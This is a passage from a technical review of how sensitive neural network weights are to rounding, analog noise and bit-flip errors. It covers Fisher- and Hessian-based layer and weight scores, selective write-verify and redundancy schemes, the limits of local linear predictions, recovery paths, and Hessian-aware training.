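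If rounding errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the grid spacing, their mean square is s²/12. Zandonati and colleagues multiply each layer's trace by the squared spacing. They also round the activations that pass between layers, score those the same way using derivatives with respect to the activations, and add all the terms to get the FIT score.

They tested it in four studies, each using a small network with three convolutional layers and a fully connected classification head. In each study, they trained the network at full precision for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then made 100 copies, randomly assigned 8, 6, 4 or 3 bits to each set of weights and activities, and trained every copy for another 30 epochs with the rounding in place. The accuracies therefore reflect the damage left after retraining, which may differ from the immediate damage.

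The table gives the rank correlation between each score and final accuracy, where 1 means the score put the networks in exactly the right order. The noise-only score leaves out the Fisher traces but covers both weights and activities. The range score replaces each trace with 1 divided by the range of the values being rounded, so it needs no derivatives.

| Study | Data | Batch normalization | FIT | Noise only | FIT, weights only | Range, weights only |
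|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| B | CIFAR-10 | No | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| C | MNIST | Yes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| D | MNIST | No | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The full score did well in all four studies, but the Fisher metric explains only part of that success. For weights alone, the Fisher metric barely improved on the range score in studies A and B, tied with it in D and did worse in C. The average correlation was 0.74 with the Fisher traces and 0.75 with the ranges. With 100 networks per study, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

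Fisher weighting helped more when the score also included activities. Compared with the noise-only score, it raised the correlation by 0.17 and 0.20 in the networks without batch normalization, but by 0.04 and 0.03 in those with it. Its main benefit may be putting errors in weights and activities on a common scale. Even so, in study C a range score covering both reached a correlation of 0.89, slightly above that of FIT.

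The test's design also makes high correlations easy to get. Going from 8 bits to 3 makes the squared spacing about 1,300 times as large, so the number of bits causes most of the variation in the score. Almost any score that rises when layers get fewer bits should correlate with accuracy. A harder test of the Fisher metric would give every network the same number of 3-bit layers and vary only which layers those were.

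The 0.90 in study D is for test pictures. The figure for training pictures was 0.98, and Zandonati and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. They also tried a larger task, labeling every pixel in street scenes, where the rank correlation across 50 networks was 0.86.

### Layer scores in larger and newer networks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare layer scores with each other or with measured damage. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) compares Fisher and Hessian scores for the layers of a spiking ResNet-18, a network whose units communicate in pulses. The two scores ranked the layers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The Fisher values were generally much smaller, however, so the two scores predict different amounts of damage.

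Even the order can be wrong when a network mixes different kinds of layers. *LampQ* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, the scores of attention layers differ greatly in scale from those of other layers. It corrects for this by rounding a few layers of each type, measuring the average drop in accuracy and rescaling that type's Fisher traces to match. The ranking then depends on some trial runs as well as derivatives.

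Comparisons of predicted and measured damage have given mixed results. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) studied a vision transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. It scored each block of layers using the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, and found a correlation of 0.88 between these scores and the measured loss from rounding.

*RAMP* (2026), which covers vision models on small processors, rounded one layer at a time and compared several scores with the resulting drop in accuracy. The Hessian trace correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with a group of the other scores. *RAMP* cautions that scores computed from the logits have a built-in advantage in such tests, because accuracy depends on the same logits. It also notes that rounding one layer at a time misses errors that build up when all layers are rounded together.

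The rankings failed more clearly on a language model. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a model that passes its data through the same layers many times. Rounding one component, the adapter, to four bits changed 11.8 percent of the model's top predictions, more than twice as many as rounding any other component. But the adapter ranked only third of 17 by a Hessian trace and last by its response to random disturbances. Neither score was quite the one described here. The Hessian used only the component's inputs, not how its outputs affected the predictions, and the random disturbances changed inputs instead of weights.

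For whole layers, one can often measure the damage directly instead of predicting it. Testing 50 layers one at a time takes 50 runs over a sample of data. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) does this for language models by rounding each layer to eight bits and measuring the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. The KL divergence ordered about 90 percent of pairs of layers the same way as the increase in the model's prediction error. A signal-to-noise score based on the logits did so for 88 percent. The Fisher metric only approximates this KL divergence, so a Fisher score would probably not do much better on these models.

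Direct measurement is much less practical for single weights than for whole layers, because a network with ten million weights would need ten million runs. Derivatives are therefore most useful for ranking individual weights.

### Checking only the sensitive weights

If a ranking is good, protecting the weights at the top should prevent most of the damage. In *SWIM*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) tested this on simulated analog chips. Write-verify, which repeatedly corrects each weight to limit its error, took an average of ten write cycles per weight in their model. They cite an estimate that checking every weight of a ResNet-18 can take more than a week.

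SWIM writes all the weights once without checking them, ranks them by the second derivative of the loss, and then checks them in batches of 5 percent, starting with the highest-ranked. It stops when accuracy is close enough to the original network's. The second derivatives come from a single backward pass that resembles backpropagation but uses squared weights and squared activations. For a classifier, the pass starts from p(1 − p) for each logit. The pass ignores interactions between logits and between units, so its result approximates the Fisher diagonal.

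In a preliminary test, the researchers added the same amount of random noise to each weight of LeNet, one weight at a time. The second derivative had a correlation of 0.83 with the drop in accuracy. The 2024 follow-up reports that the size of the weight had a correlation of 0.45, and that size identified some of the sensitive weights but missed the most sensitive ones.

The next table shows LeNet's accuracy on MNIST when each method had 10 percent of the write cycles needed to check every weight. Noise of 0.1 is typical for these devices before checking. Each accuracy is an average over 3,000 simulated chips.

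| Weights checked | Accuracy with noise of 0.1 | Accuracy with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.96% | 94.46% |
| Chosen at random | 98.03% | 94.89% |
| Largest first | 98.20% | 96.20% |
| Largest second derivative first | 98.49% | 98.12% |
| All | 98.58% | 98.58% |

At the higher noise level, SWIM recovered 89 percent of the accuracy that checking every weight would recover, compared with 42 percent for checking the largest weights first and 10 percent for choosing weights at random. Results were similar for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the write cycles, SWIM came within 0.5 points of the accuracy from checking every weight, while the other methods fell more than 2 points short.

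These experiments support the ranking of weights more strongly than the FIT correlations support the ranking of layers, because every method had the same budget and only the choice of weights differed. They measure average accuracy under independent noise, the case the formula describes.

The original SWIM assumes that every cell has the same noise, so it uses only the second derivative. But in some devices, the noise depends on the stored value. Yan and colleagues modeled cells with four levels, in which the two middle levels were two, four or six times as noisy as the outer ones. They then multiplied each second derivative by the weight's noise variance. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, again with a tenth of the write cycles.

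| Weights checked | Middle levels 2× as noisy | 4× as noisy | 6× as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.67% | 72.29% | 72.04% |
| Largest first | 77.46% | 82.02% | 83.61% |
| By second derivative | 82.89% | 84.36% | 84.93% |
| By second derivative × noise variance | 85.18% | 85.42% | 85.51% |
| All | 85.18% | 85.48% | 85.56% |

On all three devices, using both factors brought accuracy within 0.1 points of checking every weight. Leaving out the noise variance lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Checking the largest weights first was inefficient partly because their cells tended to be at the top level, where there was little noise to correct.

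### Extra memory for sensitive weights

Another way to protect a weight is to store it in r analog cells and average the readings, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √r. In *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices*, Isik, Choi and colleagues (2021) used this method with a noise model based on measurements of phase-change memory. They gave extra cells to weights with large diagonal entries in the empirical Fisher.

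Before using the Fisher scores, they took three simpler measures. They stored the sign of each weight separately and without error, stretched the small weights over more of a cell's range to reduce their relative noise, and gave extra cells to the largest weights. With an average of about one analog cell per weight, these measures brought a ResNet-50 to 66.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.6 percent without noise and almost zero with no protection. Adding the Fisher scores raised accuracy to 68.8 percent, and raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4 to 95.0 percent.

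Part of the gain may come from using more memory. The Fisher method needs an extra bit per weight to mark whether the weight is sensitive, and the count of analog cells doesn't include this bit. At two bits per cell, it takes up half a cell per weight unless the markers are compressed. Without the Fisher scores, going from one analog cell per weight to two raised accuracy from 66.0 to 70.2 percent, so using the extra half cell for plain repetition might have given much of the same improvement.

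### When weight size is a good guide

Yan and colleagues found that a weight's size is a poor guide to its sensitivity, but Galil and colleagues found that it is a good one. Galil and colleagues studied memory errors that reverse a weight's sign. A few such errors in the largest weights seriously damaged most of the 48 ImageNet classifiers they tested, whereas in many of the classifiers even 100,000 errors in randomly chosen weights did not consistently reduce accuracy.

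The two results are consistent because the studies used different kinds of error. Reversing the sign of a weight wᵢ changes it by 2|wᵢ|, so its squared error is 4wᵢ² and its score is 2Fᵢᵢwᵢ². Noise of equal size on every weight produces the same squared error for each, so the size of the weight does not appear in the score.

| Kind of error | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noise with standard deviation σ | σ² | ½Fᵢᵢσ² |
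| Noise equal to a fraction a of each weight | a²wᵢ² | ½a²Fᵢᵢwᵢ² |
| Removing the weight | wᵢ² | ½Fᵢᵢwᵢ² |
| Reversing the sign | 4wᵢ² | 2Fᵢᵢwᵢ² |

For example, suppose one weight is 0.01 with a diagonal entry of 100, and another is 1 with a diagonal entry of 1. The small weight's score is 100 times the large one's under equal noise, but only a hundredth of it for sign errors. Most trained weights are close to zero and a few are much larger, so their squares span a very wide range, and ranking by size alone can identify many of the worst sign errors. Under the formula, multiplying the squared weight by Fᵢᵢ should improve the ranking, but the result is still rough because the formula assumes small changes, and reversing a large weight is not a small change.

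The sign errors above occur in floating-point numbers, which have a separate sign bit. Many compressed networks instead store weights as eight-bit two's complement integers, where flipping the top bit changes any number by 128 steps. For example, 5 becomes −123 and 100 becomes −28. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use this format with a separate step size for each output channel, the group of weights that produces one output of a layer. All top-bit errors in a channel are then the same size, so the formula predicts that a weight's size no longer affects its rank within the channel.

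*Sensitivity-Aware Mixed-Precision Quantization for ReRAM-based Computing-in-Memory* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) includes weight size in its score, although the formula gives less reason to do so in this case. The method divides a network's filters into strips of weights and decides whether to store each strip with eight bits or four. It scores each strip by the estimated damage from removing it, which is half the strip's average diagonal Hessian entry times the squared length of its weight vector. Rounding to a shared grid causes errors that depend on the grid's spacing, so the squared spacing would be a better factor than the squared length. The method still reached 86.33 percent accuracy at 70 percent compression, but that result does not show whether the size factor helped.

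### How concentrated the damage is

Rahaman and colleagues used a proxy for bit-flip damage to score every weight in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1 percent of weights. The layers containing those weights made up 24.8 percent of the network. Protecting these layers with an error-correcting code kept accuracy at 95.0 percent when 6 percent of the stored bits were wrong. Extending the protection to the next 8 percent of weights doubled the protected share of the network but did not improve accuracy.

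This is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears, because in their fault model errors occur only in the protected layers. The 95.0 percent therefore shows that the code corrects errors well, but not that the other three-quarters of the network could tolerate them. The experiment also does not test the Fisher metric, since the researchers choose layers by injecting errors or by the size of the weights.

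The noisy-storage experiments provide more direct evidence, because noise affected the whole network. In the ResNet-50, Isik and colleagues classed about 15,000 of the 25.4 million weights (0.06 percent) as large. With the other two measures in place, giving these weights extra cells raised accuracy from almost zero to 66.0 percent. The small weights had been stretched to reduce their noise, which left the large weights noisier, so both factors in the formula may have contributed.

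Damage is also concentrated in the highest bits of each weight. In an eight-bit integer, flipping a bit changes the number by twice as much as flipping the bit below it, so the squared error is four times as large. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, the top bit accounts for 75 percent of the expected squared error and the top four for 99.6 percent. Rahaman and colleagues therefore save space by protecting only the highest bits of the weights in sensitive layers.

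## How far a local prediction reaches

The output metric uses derivatives at the trained weights, so its predictions are exact only in the limit as changes shrink to zero. Real errors are finite, and beyond some size the predictions fail. That size depends on the direction of the change and on how many layers change together.

### The terms the metric leaves out

If a network's logits vary smoothly with its weights, a perturbation d changes them by Jd + q, plus smaller terms. The Jacobian gives Jd, while q comes from the second derivatives, which multiply pairs of weight changes. The squared change in the logits is then roughly

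|Jd + q|² = dᵀ(JᵀJ)d + 2(Jd)ᵀq + |q|².

The metric keeps only the first term on the right. Doubling the perturbation multiplies that term by four, the second by eight and the third by sixteen, so the neglected terms become larger relative to it as the perturbation grows. Reversing the perturbation changes the sign of Jd but not of q, so the middle term makes the effect larger than predicted for one sign of the perturbation and smaller for the other.

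The table shows this for the two-weight network at (2, 0.5), with steps along its steep direction.

| Step length | Predicted squared change | Actual ÷ predicted, both weights raised | Actual ÷ predicted, both weights lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0425 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 38.25 | 1.80 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 425 | 4.59 | 0.02 |

A step of length 10 is nearly five times as long as the weight vector. Lowering both weights that far makes both negative, so their product is positive again. The output changes by only 2.9 overall, instead of the predicted 20.6.

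In the flat direction, the predicted change is zero for every step length. But a step of length 3 in that direction lowers the output by 2.1, almost as much as a step of length 1 in the steep direction raises it.

The prediction's error, which is everything after the linear term Jd, can be bounded in advance. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (2025) derives such a bound for weights within a fixed region. The bound grows with the square of the input's length, so it is looser for larger inputs. It relies on Taylor's theorem, which needs second derivatives along the whole step. A ReLU network lacks them at the points where a unit switches on or off, and that switching is a separate source of error.

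### Changes in one layer and in many

The metric changes as the weights move. After the steep step of length 1 in the table, with both weights raised, the top eigenvalue rises from 4.25 to 7.19 and the steepest direction turns by about 19 degrees.

All the error in the two-weight network comes from the product of the two weight changes, so the prediction is exact if only one weight changes. It is also exact for any network without activation functions, however deep, if only one layer changes. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, use this to prove that the squared-error loss of such a network never has a bump along a straight line within one layer, though it can when several layers change together.

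A similar pattern appears in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization removed. Averaging the weights of two trained networks in a single layer did not noticeably raise the loss, but averaging them in every layer did. Some of this increase may come from interactions between weights in different layers, which the full metric includes but scores that treat each layer separately leave out.

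The damage depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, moving one layer's weights toward those of another trained network raised the loss much more than random changes of the same size. Testing an approximation on random noise therefore doesn't show whether it is accurate in more damaging directions.

### Linearizing the activations instead of the weights

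The metric treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues propose a less drastic approximation in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023). They wanted to train networks on new tasks without making them worse at old ones, which requires estimating how much the outputs on the old tasks have changed.

Their method goes through the network layer by layer. Let a be the original activities entering a layer, W its original weight matrix and D the change in those weights. If changes in earlier layers have shifted the incoming activities by e, and the biases stay the same, the layer's output changes by

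Da + (W + D)e.

The method keeps every term in this expression and approximates only the activation function that follows, using its slope at the original input. For ReLU, this means each unit stays on or off as it was for a given picture before the weights changed. Linearizing in the weights instead gives Da + We, which omits De, the effect of this layer's change on the changes arriving from earlier layers.

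Linearizing in the weights omits the products of weight changes in different layers, and these products matter more in deeper networks. Suppose a ReLU network has no biases and every weight grows by 10 percent. No unit switches on or off, so with two layers the logits grow by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, and linearizing in the weights gives 1.20. With ten layers, the true factor is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, but the linear estimate is 2.00. Linearizing only the activations gives the exact answer in both cases.

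Neither approximation accounts for units that switch on or off. Suppose the two-weight network has a ReLU between its weights, and the weights change from (2, 0.5) to (−1, 1.5). The unit turns off, so the output is 0, but linearizing the activation gives −1.5 and linearizing in the weights gives 1.5.

Dhawan and colleagues compared the two estimates on pairs of networks with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on groups of ten classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different learning rates and training times. Both estimates used the same sample of pictures, and the true distance came from the full training set. The rank correlation with the true distance was 0.96 for linearized activations and 0.86 for linearized weights. On another measure, Kendall's tau, they scored 0.79 and 0.72, which means they put about 90 and 86 percent of pairs of distances in the right order.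 In a further test, the advantage of linearizing the activations grew with network depth.

Even the weaker method ordered most distances correctly, although these networks differed by whole training runs rather than small weight errors. The better method's estimate is not a quadratic function of the weight change, so it has no eigenvectors to rank, which is a drawback for mapping vulnerability. If images are available, applying this method to one known perturbation also takes about as much computation as running the changed network on them, which gives the true answer.

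It is more useful when the pictures are no longer available. One version draws artificial inputs using only the pictures' mean and covariance. In a test where networks learned six groups of classes in sequence, average accuracy was 75.6 percent with this version, compared with 71.6 percent for an older method based on the Fisher diagonal. Another version, which also stores how often each unit is on and switches units on at random at that rate, reached 72.4 percent.

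### Speed and acceleration along a damage path

Raghavan and colleagues also studied damage far too large for a single local prediction, such as the loss of most of a layer's units. They represent this damage as a path through weight space from the trained network to the damaged one. The "break-down speed" at each point on the path is vᵀGv, where v is the path's velocity and G is the metric, both computed at that point. It equals the squared rate at which the outputs change. The "break-down acceleration" is the rate at which this speed changes along the path.

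For a straight path that shrinks all the weights to zero, the published formula for the acceleration lacks a minus sign. Along this path, the two-weight network's output is (1 − t)², where t runs from 0 to 1. The output falls fastest at the start and slows down from there, so the initial acceleration is negative. Its value is −8, but the formula gives +8.

This path also shows that how fast the outputs change does not always measure the damage. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every weight by the same factor multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. The outputs change a great deal, but no predicted label changes until the weights reach zero.

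In one set of experiments, removing 80 percent of the units from a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 units reduced its performance by only about 10 percent. Removing about 60 percent of the units in any one layer of VGG-11 did not reduce its accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when the share of units removed exceeded about 90 percent for the digit network and 60 percent for VGG-11. The acceleration rose steeply at about the same points.

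Calculating the acceleration requires the metric at points along the path, including those near the collapse, so the trained weights alone are not enough to predict a collapse this way. Testing the accuracy at the same points would show the collapse directly. Raghavan and colleagues describe the acceleration as predicting these failures, but it is more useful for choosing a different path.

### Recovery paths

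When some weights fail, adjusting the others can compensate. The possible repaired networks are all the settings in which the failed weights are zero. Raghavan and colleagues looked for a path from the trained network to one of these settings that changes the outputs as little as possible on the way. The exact equation for such a path, called a geodesic, takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of weights, so they used small steps instead. Each step θ minimizes

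θᵀGθ − βθᵀv,

where v now points toward the settings with the failed weights at zero, and β sets how strongly the path heads that way. The step can be at most 0.1 long, and the method computes G again after each one.

In one test, researchers removed 30 convolutional filters and 1,000 fully connected units from VGG-11. Every network along the recovery path stayed above 87 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent before the damage. Accuracy collapsed along the straight path, which did not adjust the remaining weights.

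In another test, they removed 50 of the 60 filters in the first layer. The recovery path took at most 10 training epochs, compared with 70 for a method that removed one filter at a time and retrained after each removal. That method is slow, and removing all 50 filters at once before retraining might have taken fewer than 70 epochs, though the network would have performed poorly at first.

### Following harmless directions

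Raghavan, Tharwat and colleagues (2022) later applied the same idea to undamaged networks in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*. They looked for long paths through weight space along which the outputs hardly change. At each point, they used the metric to find a step of fixed length that changed the outputs as little as possible. A second term favored steps that also served another goal, such as learning a new task. They then took the step and evaluated the metric again.

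The two-weight network shows why the repeated evaluation matters. Moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 leaves the output unchanged. The straight-line distance between those points is 1.12, and a single straight step of that length along the direction that is flat at (2, 0.5) changes the output by −0.29.

The researchers used the method to train an 86-million-weight vision transformer on five groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, one group after another. The network then averaged 91.2 percent accuracy across all five groups, compared with 94.5 percent for the same kind of network trained on all 50 classes at once. This is good evidence that large image models have long, nearly harmless paths and that the metric can help find them. The result provides little evidence about the order of the steep directions. It also doesn't extend how far predictions about accidental changes reach,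 because a memory error moves the weights in one jump instead of along a curve.

### Errors in the exponent

Some single-bit errors change a weight so much that the size of the local prediction is meaningless. In the earlier example, flipping the highest exponent bit changed a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Averages over such errors are also misleading. If that exponent bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the weight's mean squared error is about 3 × 10⁷⁰, even though almost no copy of the network has the error. Bacellar and colleagues derive the average error for several number formats and find that the exponent contributes most of it for floating-point weights. For integers with B bits that each flip with probability p, the variance of a weight's error is p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3, in units of the squared grid spacing. This is finite and moderate, so the scores for single weights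 make more sense for integer formats.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped bits in 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the network lose more than 10 percent of its original accuracy. They tested every bit in the small digit networks, and the highest exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights in the ImageNet networks. In most of the networks, 40 to 50 percent of the weights were vulnerable. Every network had at least one weight in which a single flip could make the network lose over 90 percent of its accuracy.

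In the experiments that compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage. Most trained weights are smaller than 2 in absolute value, so their highest exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes the weight enormous. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only brings the weight closer to zero. Sign errors alone did not reach the 10 percent threshold either, since they usually change a weight by at most 2.

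The sign of the weight also mattered. A huge positive weight can produce an activation that overwhelms everything else in the network, while a huge negative weight usually drives its unit's input far below zero, where ReLU outputs zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a small digit network with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50 to 99 percent. In AlexNet, limiting each unit's activation to at most 6 reduced the share from 47 to 3 percent.

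Neither the output metric nor the Fisher diagonal directly uses a weight's sign or an upper limit on activity. For exponent errors, a rule based on the bit's value, the weight's sign and the activation function would probably identify dangerous weights better than derivatives do. Because so many weights are vulnerable, preventing the huge values is also more useful than ranking the weights.

### Training for a smaller Hessian trace

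A flatter loss might still offer some protection against bit flips. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is based on an estimate of the Hessian trace from the Hessian's 50 largest eigenvalues. They used the same 10 percent threshold to classify a weight as vulnerable.

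| Network and data | Vulnerable weights, ordinary training | Vulnerable weights, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| DeiT-tiny (a small vision transformer), ImageNet | 43.7% | 36.8% |

The share of vulnerable weights fell by 6.5 to 12 percentage points, but at least a third of the weights in every network remained vulnerable. The benefit was greater against an attacker who chooses several bits. Reducing an ImageNet ResNet-18 to chance accuracy took 31 bit flips instead of 13.

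The penalty flattened the loss less for layers near the input. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced the vulnerable share from 44.9 to 25.8 percent in the final layer, but only from 40.1 to 33.6 percent in the convolutional layers, which hold more than 99 percent of the weights. In ResNet-50, however, the share fell slightly more in the convolutional layers (6.0 points) than in the fully connected layer (5.4 points).

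Three other training methods meant to produce flatter networks barely changed the vulnerable share in the small digit network. This is not strong evidence that flatness has no effect on that share, because two of the methods did not reduce the Hessian trace on MNIST. Their average traces were 127 and 134, compared with 124 for ordinary training and 87 for training with the new penalty. The traces also varied widely between runs.

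The results also do not prove that lower curvature caused the improvement. Curvature at the trained weights describes the effect of small changes, but an exponent flip can change a weight by more than 10³⁵. The penalty also changes the weights. If it left fewer positive weights, for example, the vulnerable share could fall for that reason alone. Comparing the signs of the weights in the two sets of networks would help distinguish these explanations.

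### Checking the range before using a map

The range over which a local prediction holds differs between networks, so it is worth measuring before relying on a vulnerability map. *Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) measures how strongly noise in each of four groups of weights affects the output of a convolutional digit classifier at several noise levels. For noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01 per weight, the sensitivities stayed within 2 percent of a constant value, as a linear approximation requires.

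With simulated hardware errors equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.15, the output variance was 1.7 times the prediction. At a 50 percent higher error rate, it was 2.9 times. The formula still ranked the hardware allocations correctly, so a map can be useful for ranking even when its predicted amounts are wrong.

A similar check for a map of directions needs only a sample of pictures and the ability to run the changed network:

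1. Choose several steep eigenvectors, some less steep ones and some random directions.
2. Choose about five step lengths, from well below the expected hardware error to somewhat above it, measured with the same ruler as the map.
3. Move the weights by each length in each direction, using both signs, and record the average squared change in the logits and the accuracy.
4. Divide each squared change by the predicted value, dᵀGd.
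5. At each length, compare the measured order of the directions with the predicted order.

With 20 directions, this takes 200 runs over the sample. The ratios in step 4 should be close to 1 for the shortest steps in the steep directions. If they aren't, the likely causes are a mistake in the calculation, too few pictures used to compute the metric, or units very close to switching. When a direction's predicted change is near zero, the actual change is more informative than the ratio.

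If the results for the two signs differ more as the steps get longer, the difference comes from the middle term in the expansion, and averaging the two results cancels it. If the ratio drifts away from 1 for both signs, the cause is higher-order terms or units that switch. If the order in step 5 breaks down below the size of the expected errors, the map can still suggest where to start a direct search, but that search has to evaluate the changed network.
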